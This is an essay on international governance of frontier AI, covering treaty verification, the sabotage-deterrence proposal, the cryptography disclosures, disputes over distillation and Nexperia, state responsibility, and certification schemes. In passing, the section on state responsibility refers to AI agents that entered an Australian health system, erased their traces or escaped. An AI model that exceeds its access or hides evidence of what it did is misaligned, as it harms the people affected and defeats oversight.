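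In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technology with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need more intrusive access if the uses look alike, and if the technology is also highly integrated, that access exposes much more than what they are inspecting. Medium-range missiles were fairly easy on both counts, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their land-based ones. AI is difficult on both because its chips also have ordinary uses and one data centre may hold both company secrets and military plans.

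The draft treaty includes some concessions to this. States would be expected to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, and sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But a rival would worry most about secret projects at military sites, where the checks would be lightest.

Computer science may help soften the trade-off. In Harack's scheme, a developer's chips produce short codes that identify the data they used without revealing it. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard. The codes confirm that the data is genuine, and the inspectors' program tests it and releases only the result. The developer does not see the test, so it cannot prepare a model to pass. If two rivals trusted such a system, they could learn whether a run broke the rules without learning anything else about it. Nobody has yet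 built a system that the United States and China would trust with military secrets.

Cryptography would not hide the locations of the data centres, which governments would have to put in the register. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a party breaks the treaty. A government that remembered the strikes on Iran's declared plants would see this as a danger. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but each also had submarines that could retaliate after an attack. Nuclear weapons would still discourage a strike on American or Chinese data centres, but most other countries would be declaring targets they could not defend.

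### Whether the threat of sabotage could do the job instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival lost control of it or kept control and could use it as a weapon. Each superpower would therefore disable the other's threatening project before it finished, and since both would expect this, neither would gain by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

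This arrangement has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't depend on either state trusting the other's promises, so it offers an answer to the commitment problem. It also doesn't need a council in which the accused has a veto.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow a race but doubts it could stop AI progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left to deter them would be a missile strike, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

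The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because each side in the Cold War could expect to recognise a large missile attack. A government watching AI projects, by contrast, would have to decide which of many training runs was threatening, and when, using much of the same evidence as a treaty body but without the right to inspect. The same calculation of false alarms applies, but here the response to an alarm is an attack. So the threat of sabotage does not remove the need for verification.

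A threat also works only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. Without inspectors, a government that had decided not to build a superintelligence would find this hard to prove and might be attacked anyway, so it would have less reason to hold back. A treaty could add most here, because it would define what is forbidden and let a government that complied show that it had. Scher and colleagues' draft also keeps the threat of force, even against states that withdraw, so the two proposals are more similar than they seem.

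There is little evidence so far that deterrence of this kind is working. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects, and companies in both countries have continued to train more capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no project has yet come close enough to provoke an attack. The closest precedent is Iran, where sabotage and bombing delayed the nuclear programme but did not end it, and left the attackers knowing less about it.

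## Disputes in which companies hold the technology and the evidence

Only governments could sign a treaty on AI training, but private companies own most of the chips and models it would cover, and their staff know most about how the models behave. Companies also hold much of the evidence in disputes already under way. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Every country relies on that cryptography, but the two companies and the US government decided between them what to reveal and when.

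### Who heard about the weaknesses

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knew, too hard to solve. The new weaknesses lie in that mathematics, so users have to replace the algorithms instead of correcting a programming error. According to Anthropic (2026), the replacements already exist. These post-quantum standards were designed to withstand future quantum computers, and they do not share the weaknesses.

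| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Recent months | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and tell the US government |
| By 3 December | Britain's cyber agency has learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | US agencies say that AI companies have disclosed discoveries, but name no company or algorithm |
| 3 December | Britain confirms that the discovery is new and valid; Germany's cyber agency urges stronger encryption |
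| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves |

The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said with two other US agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. British officials agreed but could add little. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency's technology chief, when asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, said those questions were "for NSA".

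YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic, had also received a briefing, according to its chief executive. Many European governments seem to have known less than Cloudflare. Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026), which retells a Politico report, reports that EU countries worried Washington had not told them everything. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected important information to arrive late. It is unclear whether Germany had been briefed before it issued the advice reported in Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026).

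No international body appears to have been involved. UN members have endorsed a voluntary 2015 norm that encourages states to report computer vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies. Since 2024, a UN directory has listed officials governments can contact about cyber incidents. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might not apply, because a mathematical discovery is not obviously an "incident".

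There is a good case for telling few people, because anyone who learns the method can use it against every system that has not yet switched algorithms. If each government that was told had an independent 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five governments and 86% with all 193 UN members. The companies could reduce that risk by telling governments which algorithms to replace first without revealing the method, though even the name of an algorithm helps an attacker decide where to look.

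Secrecy also leaves other governments guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out from hints what had happened. One engineer inferred from the NSA's technical advice that the secret method might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. China's SM2 standard also uses a 256-bit curve. If the inference is right, Beijing has to wonder whether the NSA can read some of its traffic, and it would learn very little from an American denial.

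Anthropic handled a separate discovery more openly. On 16 November it showed outside cryptographers a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, and published it two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than attacks already known. Foreign governments could read both the attack and the assessment. Anthropic could be this open because the attack was impractical, so the case is not a model for handling a dangerous one.

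American officials prefer to manage such discoveries domestically. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". A foreign government that depends on the same cryptography has no say in how the companies carry out those commitments.

### Copying a model through its answers

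In the dispute over distillation, companies complained first and the US government then took up their complaint. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out how to get such answers from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors.

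OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could match. The pattern is visible only by comparing accounts, and only Anthropic has all the records.

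The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

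Companies have imposed restrictions of their own. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based. The restriction resembles an export control, but Anthropic, a private company, imposed it by changing its terms of service. The US government has since restricted the foreign data centres that Chinese developers rent. A 2026 Business Times report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that computing power entirely.

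The WTO is the most plausible existing body for a complaint about distillation. Its agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect valuable secrets against people who obtain them by dishonest commercial practices. But the United States would have to show that China had failed to provide this protection, not just that a Chinese company had copied a model. It would also have to explain why answers sold to millions of customers count as secrets. If the United States won, China could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States could do the same in the chip case.

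The alternatives are weaker. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, offers arbitration to private parties if both agree, but it doesn't judge disputes between states. China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The trade agreement that Washington and Beijing signed in January 2020 covers trade secrets but provides no neutral judge. It requires consultations between increasingly senior officials, and if those fail, the complaining government may act unilaterally, taking whatever measures it considers proportionate.

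An international body could still help without giving a ruling. American companies compete with those they accuse, and the agencies' advisory probably relied partly on the companies' own records. A neutral examiner could review those records in confidence and report whether the accounts belonged to one developer. China would benefit if the accusations were exaggerated. The finding would settle who sent the questions, but the governments mostly disagree about whether sending them was wrong.

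### A chipmaker with a Dutch address and a Chinese owner

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion. The chips cost a few cents each and have little to do with frontier AI. Wingtech, a Chinese company partly owned by state-linked investors, bought Nexperia in stages from 2018. In December 2024 the United States added Wingtech to its list of companies that cannot buy American technology unless the supplier has a licence, and on 29 September 2025 the affiliates rule extended that restriction to Nexperia.

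The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law, meant for emergency shortages, that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving know-how and production out of Europe. In a separate case brought by the company's other executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, though court papers showed that US officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace the chief executive to escape the American restrictions.

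China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its chips to China for cutting and packaging, so the ban stopped most of its supply. Honda halted a factory in Mexico within weeks, and other carmakers warned that they might also have to stop production.

The American and Chinese governments did most to ease the crisis. After the Busan truce, in which the United States suspended the affiliates rule, China began to exempt chips for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill, 50 days after issuing it, which is less time than a WTO complainant normally has to wait before asking for a panel. Neither side appears to have filed a complaint, and a complaint seems unlikely to have reopened the factories sooner.

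The governments settled their dispute faster than Nexperia settled its internal one, since a diplomatic agreement could lift an export ban but could not restore trust within the company. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory in October, and the Chinese side began to operate separately. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

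Wingtech had one international remedy of its own, an investment treaty between China and the Netherlands that allows an investor from one country to take the other's government to arbitration. Wingtech gave notice of a dispute under the treaty. Such treaties are a major exception to the rule that only states can bring international claims. They offer compensation, usually after several years, but a state generally cannot use them to sue a foreign company. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other.

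### When a state answers for a company

Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and only members can bring complaints at the WTO. A company therefore has to persuade a government to bring its case. The American photographic film company Kodak did so in the 1990s, when it believed that Japan was keeping Kodak products out of shops to protect its rival Fuji. The United States took the case to the WTO and lost in 1998, largely because it could not show that Japanese government measures had caused the problem.

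The same difficulty arises when a company causes the harm. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including ministries, courts and armed forces. Article 5 adds people or companies to whom the law has given official powers, such as a private firm that guards prisoners, when they use those powers. Article 8 covers anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

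| Conduct | Who acted | Whether a state is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| The order over Nexperia | A Dutch minister | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Distillation of American models | Chinese companies | Only if China instructed, directed or controlled it |
| The agent that entered an Australian health system | OpenAI | Probably not, without signs of American direction |
| Screening customers under powers delegated by law | An AI company | Possibly, under Article 5 |

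Even when conduct is attributable to a state, the state is responsible only if the conduct also breaches an obligation. The Dutch minister clearly acted for the state, but his order may have been lawful.

International courts have applied the test of control strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had helped finance, train and equip the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that the contras' own abuses were not American acts because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The Commission likewise considers that a state's ownership of a company is not enough by itself to make the company's acts those of the state. American officials often point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires organisations to support intelligence work. The law is evidence that Beijing could instruct a company, but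 it does not prove that Beijing did so. Anthropic's records might trace fraudulent accounts to a developer, but they could not show who had ordered the developer to open them.

A government may still be at fault for failing to restrain a company, because it has a duty of due diligence. In the best-known case, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the American border. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and required limits on the smelter's emissions. The tribunal also said that serious harm must be established by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that is easier to meet for sulphur damage to crops than for harm caused by an AI agent that has erased its traces. The tribunal could rule only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

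Due diligence requires a state to make an effort but not to guarantee a result. Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill that a Finnish company had built on their shared river. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have notified Argentina through their joint commission before authorising the mill, but it did not find that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. A similar duty to notify would be useful for AI, but Uruguay's duty came from a treaty about that river.

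Governments do not agree that a binding duty of this kind exists for computer networks. In 2015 a UN expert group included among its voluntary norms that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. A government that learns of an accident only when the company reports it could rely on the word "knowingly" in its defence. But after the agent incidents of 2026, the United States would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one. After another such incident, Australia's best claim would probably be that the United States knew of the danger and still required too little of its companies.

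### Changes of course that needed no treaty

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned some of the same questions as the Geneva weapons talks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In early 2026, after negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label restricts a company's role in military contracts, and officials had previously associated it with foreign adversaries.

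The dispute then went to the American courts, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

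For a time, a supplier's contract terms restrained a government more directly than thirteen years of diplomacy had. But the restraint was fragile because the Pentagon could turn to competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break and said it contained similar principles. Other countries had no part in this, although some of them might one day face the weapons. The Pentagon and its suppliers could agree on different terms next year without having to notify the diplomats in Geneva.

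On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No government had ordered the training delay, and no international body had asked for it.

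The delay took effect much faster than a treaty could have, but it probably achieved little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not promised a similar delay. Beijing cannot check that the training has stopped, so it has little reason to slow Chinese companies in response. Even without a treaty, an inspectorate could help by confirming a voluntary pause to rivals, who might then consider pausing too.

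### What could bring companies in

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes leaving the licensing of companies to national governments and creating an International AI Organization to certify those governments. The organization would check whether each country's rules and regulators met a common standard, so its inspectors would not need to examine every company. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A government would then want certification to protect its exporters.

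Countries enforce international aviation safety standards partly by restricting flights from countries that fall short. In 2015 the UN's aviation agency found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, and Thailand reformed its regulator before the agency lifted its warning in 2017. The Thai government had an incentive to comply because it needed other countries' airports more than those countries needed Thai airlines.

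That incentive would be weak for the United States, which has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Countries that banned American AI would hurt themselves badly, so they would face pressure to certify the United States whatever its rules were. It would also be hard to tell which goods embodied forbidden AI, since nothing in a finished car shows which model helped design it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by moving a disputed project into its armed forces.

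Certification also relies on national regulators who understand what companies show them. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on its approval. When a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day without waiting for the United States, which grounded it only after most other countries had. AI regulators depend on developers even more heavily. A shared AI standard might work well for years until one serious accident leads countries to impose unilateral bans.

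A more modest idea is to give a UN unit the testing access that companies already grant to government institutes in London and Washington. The UN's scientific panel has no such access. Testers can examine a model before its release by sending it tasks over a secure connection, so they do not need a copy. The unit could serve countries that have no institute of their own, and officials in Beijing or Jakarta would give its results more weight than an American certificate.

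However, companies grant such access voluntarily, and a UN unit would have little leverage over them. Even the EU, which has a large market and its own AI law, had to wait, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. Washington would also worry about what the testers might learn. A model that can find flaws in cryptography could reveal them during a test, and UN staff come from countries that would like to know about those flaws. Limiting the unit to testers whom Washington trusts would ease that worry, but the unit would lose much of the independence that would make its results useful to other countries. A possible compromise is to let the unit run a fixed set of tests and publish only the scores, but it would then miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

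The law of the sea goes furthest in giving companies a formal role. Under the UN convention, a company needs a state sponsor to mine the international seabed, and a special chamber of the sea tribunal can hear cases in which the company is a party. In 2011 the chamber advised that a sponsoring state is not automatically liable for damage the company causes, but must have laws and controls reasonably suited to preventing it. An AI treaty could similarly require each frontier developer to have a state sponsor. That would make clear in advance which government had to answer for an escaped agent, and would let a tribunal ask the developer directly for its records.

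Companies can try to avoid such a system by choosing a government outside it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been working through the seabed authority with small Pacific states as sponsors, applied instead for permission under the law of the United States, which has never joined the convention. Moving data centres would be harder for a frontier AI developer than filing a new application is for a mining company, but most of the leading developers are already in the United States and would not need to move.
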